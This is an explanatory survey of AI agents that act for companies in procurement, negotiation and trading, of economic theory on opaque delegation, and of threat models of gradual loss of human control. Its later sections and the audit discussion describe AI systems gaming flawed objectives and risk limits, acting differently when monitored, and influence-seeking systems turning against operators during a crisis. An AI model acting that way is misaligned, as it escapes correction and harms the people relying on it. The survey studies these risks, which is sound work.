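# AI Systems as Institutional Actors: Contracts, Markets and Complex Systems Run Without Full Human Understanding

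## AI systems that act for institutions: basic terms and three areas of use

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or sending offers, using authority that someone has delegated to it. In late 2026 companies use AI agents to bargain with suppliers, buy software, trade shares and carry out office and computing work. Often nobody involved can say why the system picked one supplier over another or agreed to a particular price. That matters to the people who bear the consequences of the decision and to the courts and regulators who may have to judge it.

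In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) classify certain advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. The claim is about what these systems do in practice, such as screening job applicants or determining loan approvals, and implies nothing about consciousness or personhood.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a product manager asks an AI agent to build a company website. The site needs a login page, which many companies buy from an outside vendor. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) uses this case to explain tools that Amazon added in November 2026 to AWS Marketplace, its online shop for business software. The agent expands a short request into a long list of requirements, finds a suitable vendor, reviews the contract terms and checks the vendor's security records.

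If the vendor is willing to negotiate the price, the agent bargains. Shao's example omits this step, but *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to settle binding terms with suppliers. The agent signs by sending a command. In May 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened an interface that lets a program accept an offer and track the charges (AWS, 2026). If the company has set a budget and approved this category of purchase in advance, the deal goes through without a person reading the terms.

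The company in this story is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an AI agent to act on its behalf. The vendor is the counterparty, the usual term for the other side of a contract or trade, and it may well have its own agent.

Delegation connects the operator and the agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish it from splitting a job into parts because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result. In the website purchase, authority is easy to locate because it is the budget. Accountability is harder to locate because the agent owns nothing that a court could take. A 2026 Delaware draft bill would create a legal entity managed by an AI agent.

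*Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several ways operators can limit the authority they give an agent. The authority may apply only in one region, only until a certain date, or only after several people approve. The agent may also be allowed to pass its authority down a chain of other agents, up to a fixed length. Such chains are common. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a financial firm whose agent relies on one company's model, another's data and perhaps a third party's agent, each with its own suppliers.

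Definitions of "agent" vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale that reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A wider definition that includes partly autonomous systems is more useful for institutions, because a system with a $500 spending limit still spends its operator's money.

### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

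Delegation comes in three degrees: the system advises and a person acts, the system acts once a person approves, or the system acts alone. The trading agents that the brokerage Robinhood released in September 2026 offer all three. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a customer can ask the agent for research, require it to ask for confirmation before each trade, or set up a "Loop" that trades while the customer sleeps.

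Finer scales exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. The framework itself adopts five levels from Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define each level by what is left for the user to do:

- direct every action;
- plan and work jointly with the agent;
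- give advice when the agent, which leads, asks for it;
- approve actions in specified risky situations;
- watch, with an emergency off switch and no other means of stepping in.

In practice, the degree of delegation depends more on the action than on the system. A company on AWS Marketplace sets rules for which purchases need a person's approval, so the same agent acts alone on a one-month trial but waits for approval on an annual contract. These rules set an authorization threshold, the size or kind of action above which a human must approve. An executive at Vanta, a firm that automates compliance checks, told Shao to expect full autonomy for small, frequent purchases and a human in the loop for deals of seven figures or more.

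The threshold should probably depend on reversibility as well as price. Tomašev and colleagues also sort tasks by whether they can be undone. They call for stricter controls on irreversible acts, such as sending an email outside the company, deleting a database or executing a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. A cheap but irreversible act may therefore need a human check more than an expensive purchase that can be refunded.

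Approval can also become a formality. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of their fourth level, and *Trustworthy agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission. Anthropic's coding product now lets users approve a whole plan at the start. A manager who approves requests without reading them has let the agent act alone, though the company's rules still describe a system that acts only after approval.

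### Written rules and learned rules

Automated contracting is much older than AI agents. *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (Nenadic, 2026) describes contract generators, which assemble a document from clauses written by lawyers, according to the answers a customer gives. Nenadic and colleagues found that generators had produced 18% of the privacy policies on Swiss websites. A programmer can trace a clause in such a policy to the customer's answer and the line of code that inserted it. A standing order to sell a share when its price drops below $40 is just as easy to trace.

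In machine learning, by contrast, people write a learning procedure and give it an objective, and the machine then produces the program that meets it, as the law and economics professor Gillian Hadfield explains in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024). In the large language models behind current agents, that program consists of hundreds of billions of numbers. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), developers first train the model to predict the next word in a text. They then adjust it towards answers that human raters score highly, or towards a set of principles, and finally add instructions, known as a system prompt, that are generally hidden from users. No one writes a rule for choosing between two sign-in vendors at any of these stages.

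Developers can record a learned rule completely without being able to explain it. The system can be written as a function *f* that takes an input *x* (the request, the vendors' pages, the prices) and the learned numbers *θ*, and returns an action *f*(*x*, *θ*). A developer who stores *x*, *θ*, the action and any random choices can rerun the calculation next year and get the same result. But the record does not provide a shorter statement, such as "the agent rejects vendors without an audit report", that also holds for untried inputs. Investigators can change one part of *x* and rerun the system, and may learn that a rejected vendor would have won at $10 less. This result may not hold for similar cases. If they ask the agent for its reasons, its answer is another output of the same function, which may or may not describe the calculation that produced the purchase.

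Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues further trained a language model on one narrow task, writing code with security holes. The model then advised a user with marital trouble to hire an assassin, which the original model did not do. Although the researchers had chosen the extra training themselves, they still needed to explain why it led to this advice.

Some uses of a learned system don't require an explanation because people can check the result directly. Shao describes an agent from the compliance firm Drata that compares a vendor's documents with 50 to 60 security requirements and quotes the passage that supports its conclusion on each one. A reviewer can check the quotation without knowing how the model found it. A reviewer can't check a bargaining agent's result this way, because whether the agent could have got a better price depends on what the counterparty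 would have accepted, and the counterparty has no reason to reveal that.

### Where opacity comes from

Opacity means that people cannot get a reliable explanation of why a system decided as it did. Two sources of opacity are learned rules and secrecy. For example, a vendor's agent may follow instructions that the buyer never sees. Secrecy is the simplest source to remove, because whoever holds the information could release it. Some secrecy is legitimate, however. A buyer has good reason to hide the highest price it would pay, because a seller who knew that price would charge it.

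People cannot understand a system that acts too fast and too often, even when every rule is written and public. Roberts reports that various agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on Robinhood's platform in late September 2026. At ten seconds per transaction, reviewing one day's trading would take about 83,000 hours, or a full working day for more than 10,000 people.

Interaction between systems also makes their behavior harder to understand. Suppose one shop always prices a book 1% below its rival, and the rival always prices it 25% above the first shop. Each round of adjustment multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so after ten rounds a $20 book costs about $168. Both rules are simple, but neither owner chose that price. The joint result is far harder to foresee when thousands of participants use learned rather than written rules. Tomašev and colleagues describe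 a related problem in chains of agents. Each agent carries out any request that does not trigger a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain unquestioned.

These sources need different remedies. Disclosure addresses secrecy but does little to explain learned rules. Slowing a market down gives people time to look, but they may still be looking at hundreds of billions of numbers.

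### Contracts, markets and administration in late 2026

AI agents now find suppliers, review contract terms, negotiate and accept offers, and the AWS Marketplace release of November 2026 covers most of these steps. Nenadic finds that individuals and small businesses increasingly generate contracts with chatbots, that evidence on how they do it remains scarce, and that clients with money still want a law firm for high-stakes deals. Delegation has the greatest effect in negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that once a firm authorises an agent to bargain, the agent's offers and concessions directly fix the contract terms. Automation also makes it worthwhile to bargain with suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator's time, so a systematic error repeats across all of them.

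In markets, the Robinhood release made trading agents available to about 29 million customers, who need no technical skill to use them. More than 150,000 had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical tool. Robinhood gives each agent a separate account and lets customers cap what it can trade. Roberts reports that it is unclear who would be liable for a bad trade. Robinhood compares taking an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend.

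Uses in administration and technical operations are more varied. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the lead agent of a café run by AI had advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by telephone and made job offers. In computing, Anthropic describes coding agents that hand parts of a task to other agents working in parallel. It is less clear how public offices use AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make the broad claim that government agencies increasingly rely on it to generate, interpret and execute policy. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* gives a firmer but smaller example. In October 2026, the chairman of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, discussed the AI that the agency is still building to police them.

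### What differs from relying on people

A large company works even though no one in it understands all of it. The product manager who wanted a website may not have known which sign-in service to choose. Without an agent, the manager would have relied on a colleague in IT, who would have relied on an outside auditor's report. Investors hand their money to asset managers, who send orders through brokers. People also commonly use contracts that neither party wrote, such as Apple's default licence, which covers close to a million apps. Hadfield regards this kind of dependence as the main human achievement, and credits the norms and institutions that let people count on others to do what they should. Opacity alone cannot be the objection to AI agents, because people already rely on employees whose brains are no easier to read than a neural network.

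The better objection is that what lets us trust people does not automatically carry over to AI systems. A new business has to register a name, an address and someone who can be sued. Hadfield noted in 2024 that an AI agent could start doing business with none of these. She predicted that courts would struggle to hold operators responsible for conduct the operators could not have anticipated, because liability usually depends on what a person should have foreseen. People also predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works poorly for predicting a language model. The economist Markus Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for cases where one party can predict the other's responses but is systematically misread in return.

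AI agents also differ from human buyers in that they can be copied, and this is possibly the largest difference. Unrelated mistakes by many human buyers tend to cancel out. According to Hadfield and Koh, a market can absorb the errors of AI shoppers if each buyer is too small to move prices and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Agents that share one underlying model are likely to share its errors.

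Some of the differences favour AI agents. An operator can scrutinise an agent more closely than a job applicant would accept, by logging everything it receives and sends and by testing a thousand copies before trusting one with money.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory shows what follows if certain assumptions hold, and it can provide a standard for comparison. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* scores agents against the outcome that bargaining theory derives for fully rational parties. Theory cannot show whether real agents satisfy those assumptions.

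Experiments can isolate causes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents representing 69 of the company's employees made 186 deals over real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone before agreeing. The company ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. As a seller, the stronger model earned an average of $2.68 more per item, and the random assignment lets Anthropic attribute that difference to the model itself. The experiment cannot show how agents would behave among strangers, with more than a $100 budget at stake.

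The same project shows that people's survey answers may not reflect their results. Participants with the weaker model did measurably worse but did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by the weaker model 4.06 and deals by the stronger one 4.05.

Field trials, which put an agent in charge of a real shop or purchasing desk, are realistic but usually lack a comparison group to show how a person would have done in the same job. Case reports of failures show that something can happen and, at best, how it happens. They don't show how often, because purchases that go smoothly are rarely reported. Much of the information about late 2026 comes from product announcements, which show what companies can buy but are weak evidence of how customers use it.

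Results about particular models also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, Hadfield and Koh cited a test of strategic economic reasoning on which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. Robinhood's customers in 2026 choose among models several generations newer. Findings about how people supervise machines probably stay useful longer.

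## Economic theory: what changes when an agent's decisions cannot be read

Economists' standard account of delegation is the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company, hires an agent, such as a human buyer, to act on its behalf. The buyer's interests differ from the company's, and the buyer knows things that the company does not. The company cannot see how hard the buyer searched for a good price, a problem economists call hidden action. It also could not tell before hiring whether the buyer was good at the job, a problem called hidden information.

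The usual remedies are contracts that pay for results, audits, and sanctions such as dismissal. Occasionally a contract solves the problem completely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the textbook case, in which only the agent knows what a project will cost. If the agent has enough money and does not mind risk, the principal can sell the project to the agent for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps all the returns, so it has every reason to run the project well. An AI agent owns nothing, so it cannot buy the project and a fine would not deter it.

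The old framework still covers a good deal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies it to AI agents and finds familiar problems: operators know too little about what an agent can do, their instructions leave gaps, and the agent may pass work on to other agents. But the Princeton economist Brunnermeier argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that delegating to an AI agent is a different kind of problem. He presented the paper that August at Jackson Hole, an annual meeting of central bankers.

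### What counts as understanding

In most economic models, people know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. Two traders may disagree about how likely interest rates are to rise, but both know what a rise is. They can narrow their disagreement by talking or by paying someone to check the facts. Brunnermeier calls this use of the same terms "shared understanding" and argues that people may not have it with AI agents.

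His Definition 1 ties understanding to a particular question. The question specifies a quantity *a* to work out, a class of interventions (changes in circumstances under which the answer must still hold), and a tolerance *ε* within which two answers count as the same. A model *M* answers the question with understanding if, for every correct refinement *M′* and every intervention *i* in the class,

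‖*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)‖ ≤ *ε*.

In words, adding correct detail never changes the answer by more than the tolerance.

Suppose a buyer wants to predict, to within $200, what a vendor's AI agent will accept for 100 software licences. The buyer's model is that the agent accepts $5,000 at the end of each quarter. In fact, the agent gives this price only to buyers who mention a rival offer, and otherwise holds out for $5,500. The buyer's model is accurate enough for someone who always mentions a rival offer, but for someone who might not, it could be off by $500.

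Understanding in this sense is more than successful forecasting. A model can forecast well for years and then fail when someone changes the rules, because people adapt to the new rules. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Under Definition 2, understanding is asymmetric when, for a given class of questions, one party understands how the other will respond to the relevant situations and interventions, but the second party's best available model of the first fails Definition 1 and so is systematically wrong about it. Brunnermeier thinks language models could gain this advantage because they learn from a vast amount of what people have written about themselves. He adds that people still have local, private and unwritten knowledge that the training data may lack.

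Definition 3 extends understanding to groups. A group understands something if its members' partial models pass Definition 1 when combined through institutions that each member can justifiably trust. Trust is justified if at least one member understands each part, and if institutions can evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. Brunnermeier calls this societal understanding when the group is society as a whole. The product manager once relied on such understanding to buy a login service on the advice of a colleague and an outside auditor. If an AI agent makes the choice by a rule that nobody understands, the condition that at least one member understands each part is not met.

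### Move 37 and aspirin

In March 2016, DeepMind's AI system AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but it later helped AlphaGo win. In Brunnermeier's view, AlphaGo understood the game at that moment, while the experts' best model of AlphaGo was wrong. This asymmetry disappeared once the commentators had worked out the logic of the move.

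The example fits Definition 2 loosely. The definition concerns how well each party predicts the other's responses, whereas AlphaGo's advantage lay mainly in judging positions on the board. Everyone also knew that AlphaGo's objective was to win, while a purchasing agent's counterparty may not know the agent's objective. The delay, however, applies well to markets, where an explanation that arrives an hour after a trade may be of little use to the other party.

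Aspirin is the opposite case. Companies sold it from 1899, but scientists did not explain how it works until 1971. Brunnermeier argues that society understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it all along. Doctors had observed its effects, people had reason to trust the institutions that checked them, and the 1971 explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it.

Aspirin's mechanism could stay unexplained for seventy years without causing trouble because aspirin is stable, so a trial result stays valid, and because a finite number of trials can cover its limited range of effects. Aspirin also cannot influence its own trials. An AI agent may change with every update, can take new kinds of action as it becomes more capable, and might behave differently when tested. These differences are of degree, though, and an agent that only reorders printer paper, on a model that nobody updates, is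 closer to aspirin than to AlphaGo.

People may not need to understand how a system reached a result if they can check the result directly. Brunnermeier cites the mathematician Terence Tao on the extreme case of proofs that a computer has verified as correct but no mathematician has understood. Few business decisions can be checked as reliably as a mathematical proof.

### Four differences from ordinary delegation

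Brunnermeier lists four ways in which delegating to an AI agent differs from the standard principal-agent problem. One is that the principal cannot see the agent's decision rule, even by logging everything the agent reads and sends. In the standard problem, an employer may not know how hard a buyer worked, but knows what hard work looks like.

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, the University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan questioned whether humans are any easier to explain than AI systems. He also pointed out that finance already copes with opacity by requiring capital, collateral and margins, which absorb losses whatever caused them. The best reply is probably that people are still easier for other people to predict. How much easier depends on how well people can predict AI agents, which only testing can determine.

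Human and AI agents also fail for different reasons. A human agent in the standard model shirks out of self-interest, whereas an AI agent departs from what its operator wants because its objective left something out. *Governing AI Agents* broadly supports this contrast. In early 2025 it found limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. Even without self-interest, they can fail their users, for instance by using confidential information for marketing.

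Audits also reveal less about an AI agent's decisions. An auditor who samples a human buyer's orders can usually reconstruct the reasoning behind them, while a sample of an AI agent's orders shows what it bought but not the rule it followed. Some models also acted differently when they had cues that they were being monitored, in experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. Brunnermeier notes that these experiments show the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use. Audits still keep much of their value, because an overcharge of $10,000 shows up in the accounts whether a person or an AI agent agreed to it.

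The last difference concerns what agents say about themselves. In standard theory, a principal can design a contract under which the agent does best by revealing the truth. An insurer, for example, can offer a cheap policy that leaves the driver to pay the first $2,000 of any damage, and an expensive policy that covers everything. Careful drivers choose the cheap one, which reveals that they are careful. Brunnermeier argues that an AI agent has no private type, such as a driver's carefulness, to reveal, and that its explanations come from the same opaque process as its decisions. They are "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that can be made freely, with nothing to ensure they are true.

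Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already suggested a possible way round this. When a human overrides a system, the system loses more by its own standard if its goals are far from the human's. Its willingness to ask for human input might therefore be a costly signal that its goals are close. They recognized that a badly aligned system could ask often about matters where it has little to lose, but thought a more complex design that also accounts for which actions the system asks about might work.

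### Objectives that leave something out

The point about incomplete objectives has the most established economics behind it, because economists have studied the same problem in contracts for decades. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify every fact. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI system's reward to writing such a contract. They conclude that AI agents optimise something, but that we cannot be sure what it is.

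Human workers and AI agents differ in how the gaps in their contracts get filled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases, because custom, the courts and the fear of being fired supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Agents built on language models probably do better than the robot, since they have learned from human text and work under further instructions. As Brunnermeier says, misalignment arises most naturally in systems that maximise an explicit figure, such as some trading programs.

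A trading program can also exploit a gap in the rule that is meant to restrain it. Banks often limit risk with a measure called value-at-risk. At the 99% level, it is the loss that a position should exceed no more than 1% of the time. Now take a position that gains 1 with probability 99.5% and loses 300 with probability 0.5%. On average it loses money:

0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 300 = −0.505.

But the loss of 300 falls entirely within the 1% of outcomes that the measure excludes, so the 99% limit shows no loss. If the program trades a hundred times as much, it could lose 30,000 and the limit would still show no loss.

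Spreading the money over three independent positions of this kind would breach the limit, because the chance that at least one fails is about 1.5%. The limit therefore gives a program an incentive to put everything into a single bet.

A program that knew the true odds and maximised average profit would avoid the position anyway. The damage also requires a gap in how the program estimates profit. A run of 100 such trades contains no loss about 61% of the time, so a program that learned from a short record would probably estimate a steady gain. Brunnermeier, who describes the problem with value-at-risk in words, stresses that a system can reach this outcome without intending to deceive anyone.

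Anyone who looks at the position in this example can see what is wrong with it, so the example does not depend on opacity. A better measure would also catch the problem, since the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is a loss of 149.5. Opacity causes harm when nobody can list the possible outcomes, or when nobody knows which measure the program has found a way around.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what can happen when a system maximises only some of the things its designers value. In one example, the designers of a platform care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The platform's value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and the system maximises only revenue and engagement. The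 total can first rise to 20, when all four stand at 5, so a designer who checked early would conclude that the system was working well. If the system continues, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1.

They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective that omits something the principal values eventually pushes the principal's welfare below any given level, provided the omitted quantity can fall far enough. The principal can do better by revising the objective periodically. This does not require anyone to read the decision rule, but someone has to track diversity and well-being.

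Another remedy comes from the economics of employment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall the argument that teachers should be paid a fixed salary rather than a bonus for test scores, because a bonus draws effort away from teaching that tests do not measure. Likewise, an operator could put less weight on the price an AI agent obtains if the agent might otherwise sacrifice quality or a supplier's goodwill.

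These gaps may become more dangerous as agents become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces catastrophic results, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to specify a safe objective. Most documented cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem is a reason to track how the harm changes as agents improve, but it does not show that a purchasing agent of 2026 meets the conditions.

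Small errors in representing a person can also add up. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI stand-ins search an infinite population for suitable partners on people's behalf, but represent those people imperfectly. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person. A company choosing a long-term partner may be closer to this case than one choosing a supplier on price alone.

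### Prices and shock absorption

When a trader discovers good news about an asset and buys it, the price rises, and others infer from the rise what the trader knows. In his slides for the talk, Brunnermeier writes the price *P* as a function *f* of traders' information, so learning from a price means inverting *f*.

Suppose everyone knows that a certain fund buys a stock until the price has risen by half the gain the fund expects. Other traders can then infer from a $2 rise that the fund expects a gain of $4. Now suppose an AI agent runs the fund, and other traders know only that it may push the price up by anywhere from a tenth of the expected gain to all of it. The same $2 rise could mean an expected gain of anywhere from $2 to $20. The agent's information has affected the price, but other traders cannot recover that information from the price.

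Brunnermeier expects that traders without good AI tools would then have less protection against better-informed ones, so some would leave and markets would break down sooner. He also expects that passive investing, which relies on other people's research to set sensible prices, would lose some of its appeal.

People would also be less willing to trade against price moves. If a share falls from $100 to $90 and a trader knows that a fund sold only because it needed cash, the trader will buy, which slows the fall. A trader who cannot tell why the fund sold, and thinks it equally likely that the fund discovered the share is worth only $80, expects an average value of $90 and has no reason to buy. Even a trader who is sure the price is too low may hold back, because it could fall further before it recovers and many investors cannot wait. Human traders would then absorb fewer shocks and might amplify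 some.

This explains why people might withdraw, but not why nobody would replace them. Rajan asked whether AI could go on buying when humans panic. Brunnermeier himself says algorithms already supply most of the liquidity in markets, the standing readiness to buy and sell. If so, the effect on stability depends less on human traders than on what the automated ones do under stress, which he does not establish.

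Rajan considered correlated behaviour a greater danger, and gave portfolio insurance in the 1987 crash as an example. To see how alike current systems are, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, because systems that write differently may still sell at the same moment.

Prices for ordinary goods could also reflect people's preferences less accurately if many shoppers' agents share an error, such as favouring one marketplace. Hadfield and Koh point out that this does not necessarily leave consumers worse off. In one model, the gap between what people prefer and what their agents choose lowers market prices, and consumers can gain overall despite the agents' mistakes.

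### Testing the theory

Brunnermeier calls his discussion of policy speculative and the disrupted market a "tail scenario", and he thinks the benefits of AI for finance probably outweigh the risks. Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, reported that the paper had few equations and that central bankers were more concerned with AI's nearer-term effects. The paper contains no measurements and leaves to future research how to track the gap between AI systems' understanding and society's.

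Definition 1 makes measurement harder because a claim to understand something can be refuted but never confirmed. Finding a correct refinement that changes the answer refutes the claim, and another such refinement may always turn up. An experiment could therefore show only that an AI agent has not failed so far, not that it understands people in this sense. The other half of Definition 2 is also hard to test because it refers to the best available model of the AI agent. If one team of analysts fails to predict an agent, another team may have had a better model.

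Definition 2 also leaves out much of what might worry an operator. An erratic system that buys the wrong goods for no discernible reason understands nothing, so its relation to its operator is not asymmetric in Brunnermeier's sense. Two AI traders that cannot read each other do not fit the definition either. The theory applies when a counterparty's agent outwits the operator's agent, but not when the operator's agent malfunctions, and an operator who finds an unexplained loss may be unable to tell which happened.

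*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programmed opponents, and a player could win consistently only by spotting the opponent's pattern. The strongest models won more often than people did. This fits the idea that AI agents can be better than people at anticipating others, although the opponents were simple programs, not people.

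The second half of the study fits the theory less well. Wang and colleagues used an AI tool to search for short, readable programs that predict each player's next move. The programs it found predicted play better than the standard models from behavioural economics. The program for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was similar to the one for humans but kept a more elaborate model of the opponent. So people could get a readable account of how a language model played, at least in a game with three moves. The researchers caution that such a program may not match the process that produced the moves. It might therefore fail if the game changed, and Definition 1 is about that kind of change.

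The study is also relevant to Rajan's question of whether the contest is between humans and AI, or between humans with AI on both sides. An AI tool found the readable programs. If supervisors and counterparties can use such tools too, their best model of an AI agent may be much better than any that an unaided person could produce.

A fuller test would have AI agents and people negotiate or trade with one another. Researchers would choose the situations and the tolerance in advance, then ask each side to predict how the other would respond, including to changes neither had seen before. If the theory is right, the agents' predictions should mostly fall within the tolerance, while predictions from even the best human models should fall outside it, consistently in one direction. The theory would be weakened if people using readable models predicted the agents about as well as the agents predicted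 people. If both sides predicted badly, their mutual incomprehension could still be dangerous, but it would not give the agents the strategic advantage that worries Brunnermeier.

The theory's claims about markets could be wrong even if its other claims are right. As AI agents' share of trading grows, share prices should become worse guides to companies' later earnings, and human traders should buy less after price falls they cannot explain. If prices remained as good a guide as before, and markets recovered from shocks as quickly, that would be evidence against the claims about markets, even if nobody could explain the trades.

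## Arguments that growing delegation could end in loss of control

An operator whose AI agent keeps losing to a cleverer counterparty can normally switch the agent off. Since 2019, several researchers have argued that society as a whole could lose this option without anyone choosing to give it up. In their accounts, each act of delegation makes sense at the time and the agents mostly do their jobs, but the combined effect of all the delegation is harmful.

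In all of these accounts, organisations give decisions to AI because it makes them faster or more cheaply, and organisations that hold back fall behind. People then get out of practice at making these decisions, while the systems become too complicated to follow. By the time people want to take the decisions back, they cannot do so without ruinous losses. The accounts differ over what goes wrong in the meantime and when it becomes too late.

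### Goals that are easy to measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the premise that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Someone trying to get Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no such quick test for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her. He argues that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, and so widens the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goal.

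Institutions steer AI by proxies, such as using profit to measure value to customers, or the number of complaints to measure the quality of policing. These proxies work at first but fail under stronger optimisation, because a company can also raise profits by manipulating its customers, and a police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them. People notice and add restrictions. Eventually fixing the proxies becomes too hard for people, so they delegate it to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals.

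In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, results also improve before they get worse, but the designers can recover by revising the objective. Christiano worries that people may lose the ability to revise it. He expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and the process would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

In the second half of the post, Christiano describes a different mechanism, with a definite point of no return. Training favors systems that perform well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because good performance earns it more responsibility, so developers could select such systems unintentionally. Christiano does not know how often this would happen, but finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

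Society reaches the point of no return when it could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from a breakdown than from behaving well. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. There might be little warning, because people who promptly fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one.

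This half of the argument does involve something like a hostile act, because the systems turn against their operators. A reader who doubts that training produces influence-seeking systems can reject this half and still accept the one about proxies.

### Firms that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) attributes the danger of losing control to competition between firms. In his story, technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Automating lets firms close deals faster, and those that don't automate fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to supply one another, forming what Critch calls the "production web", until together they can operate with no input from anyone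 else.

Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing, partly because the firms abandon human-run banks for digital currencies and leave no paper trail in ordinary money. Lawyers cannot show harm, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and the goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time people agree that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

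Critch tells the story three times. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding faster production, whoever supplies it. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one walker is distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Shutting down or correcting a single company would therefore achieve little, and it may be easier to change the competitive conditions for everyone. In the version with automated banks, some people ask governments to shut down the web of companies, but governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

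In the story, competition explains why firms would produce and reinvest as much as they can, but not why their owners would never receive the proceeds. An AI manager that served its shareholders would not let them run out of water. Critch describes the firms' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters, which suggests that the managers are misaligned in the ordinary sense and that aligning each one better would prevent the disaster.

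The story can still hold despite this objection if the boards themselves cause the drift. A board might tell its AI manager to stop asking for guidance because the meetings slow the company down. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, yet none would do so alone. This version is coherent, but the outcome depends on how much the meetings slow a company down, which Critch does not estimate.

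### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It begins with the present economy, in which consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A person can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns a living too.

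According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The researchers think the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen an economy or a state without it.

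If AI does the work, institutions no longer depend on human labor. People also become less able to steer them deliberately, since a strike achieves little when software can replace the strikers. Automating the police and army would remove the officers who might refuse an order.

The main historical evidence is the "rentier state", a country that lives on revenue such as oil money and therefore depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. The analogy supports only a tendency, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may outlast the state's dependence on its citizens' taxes, even though that dependence helped to create them.

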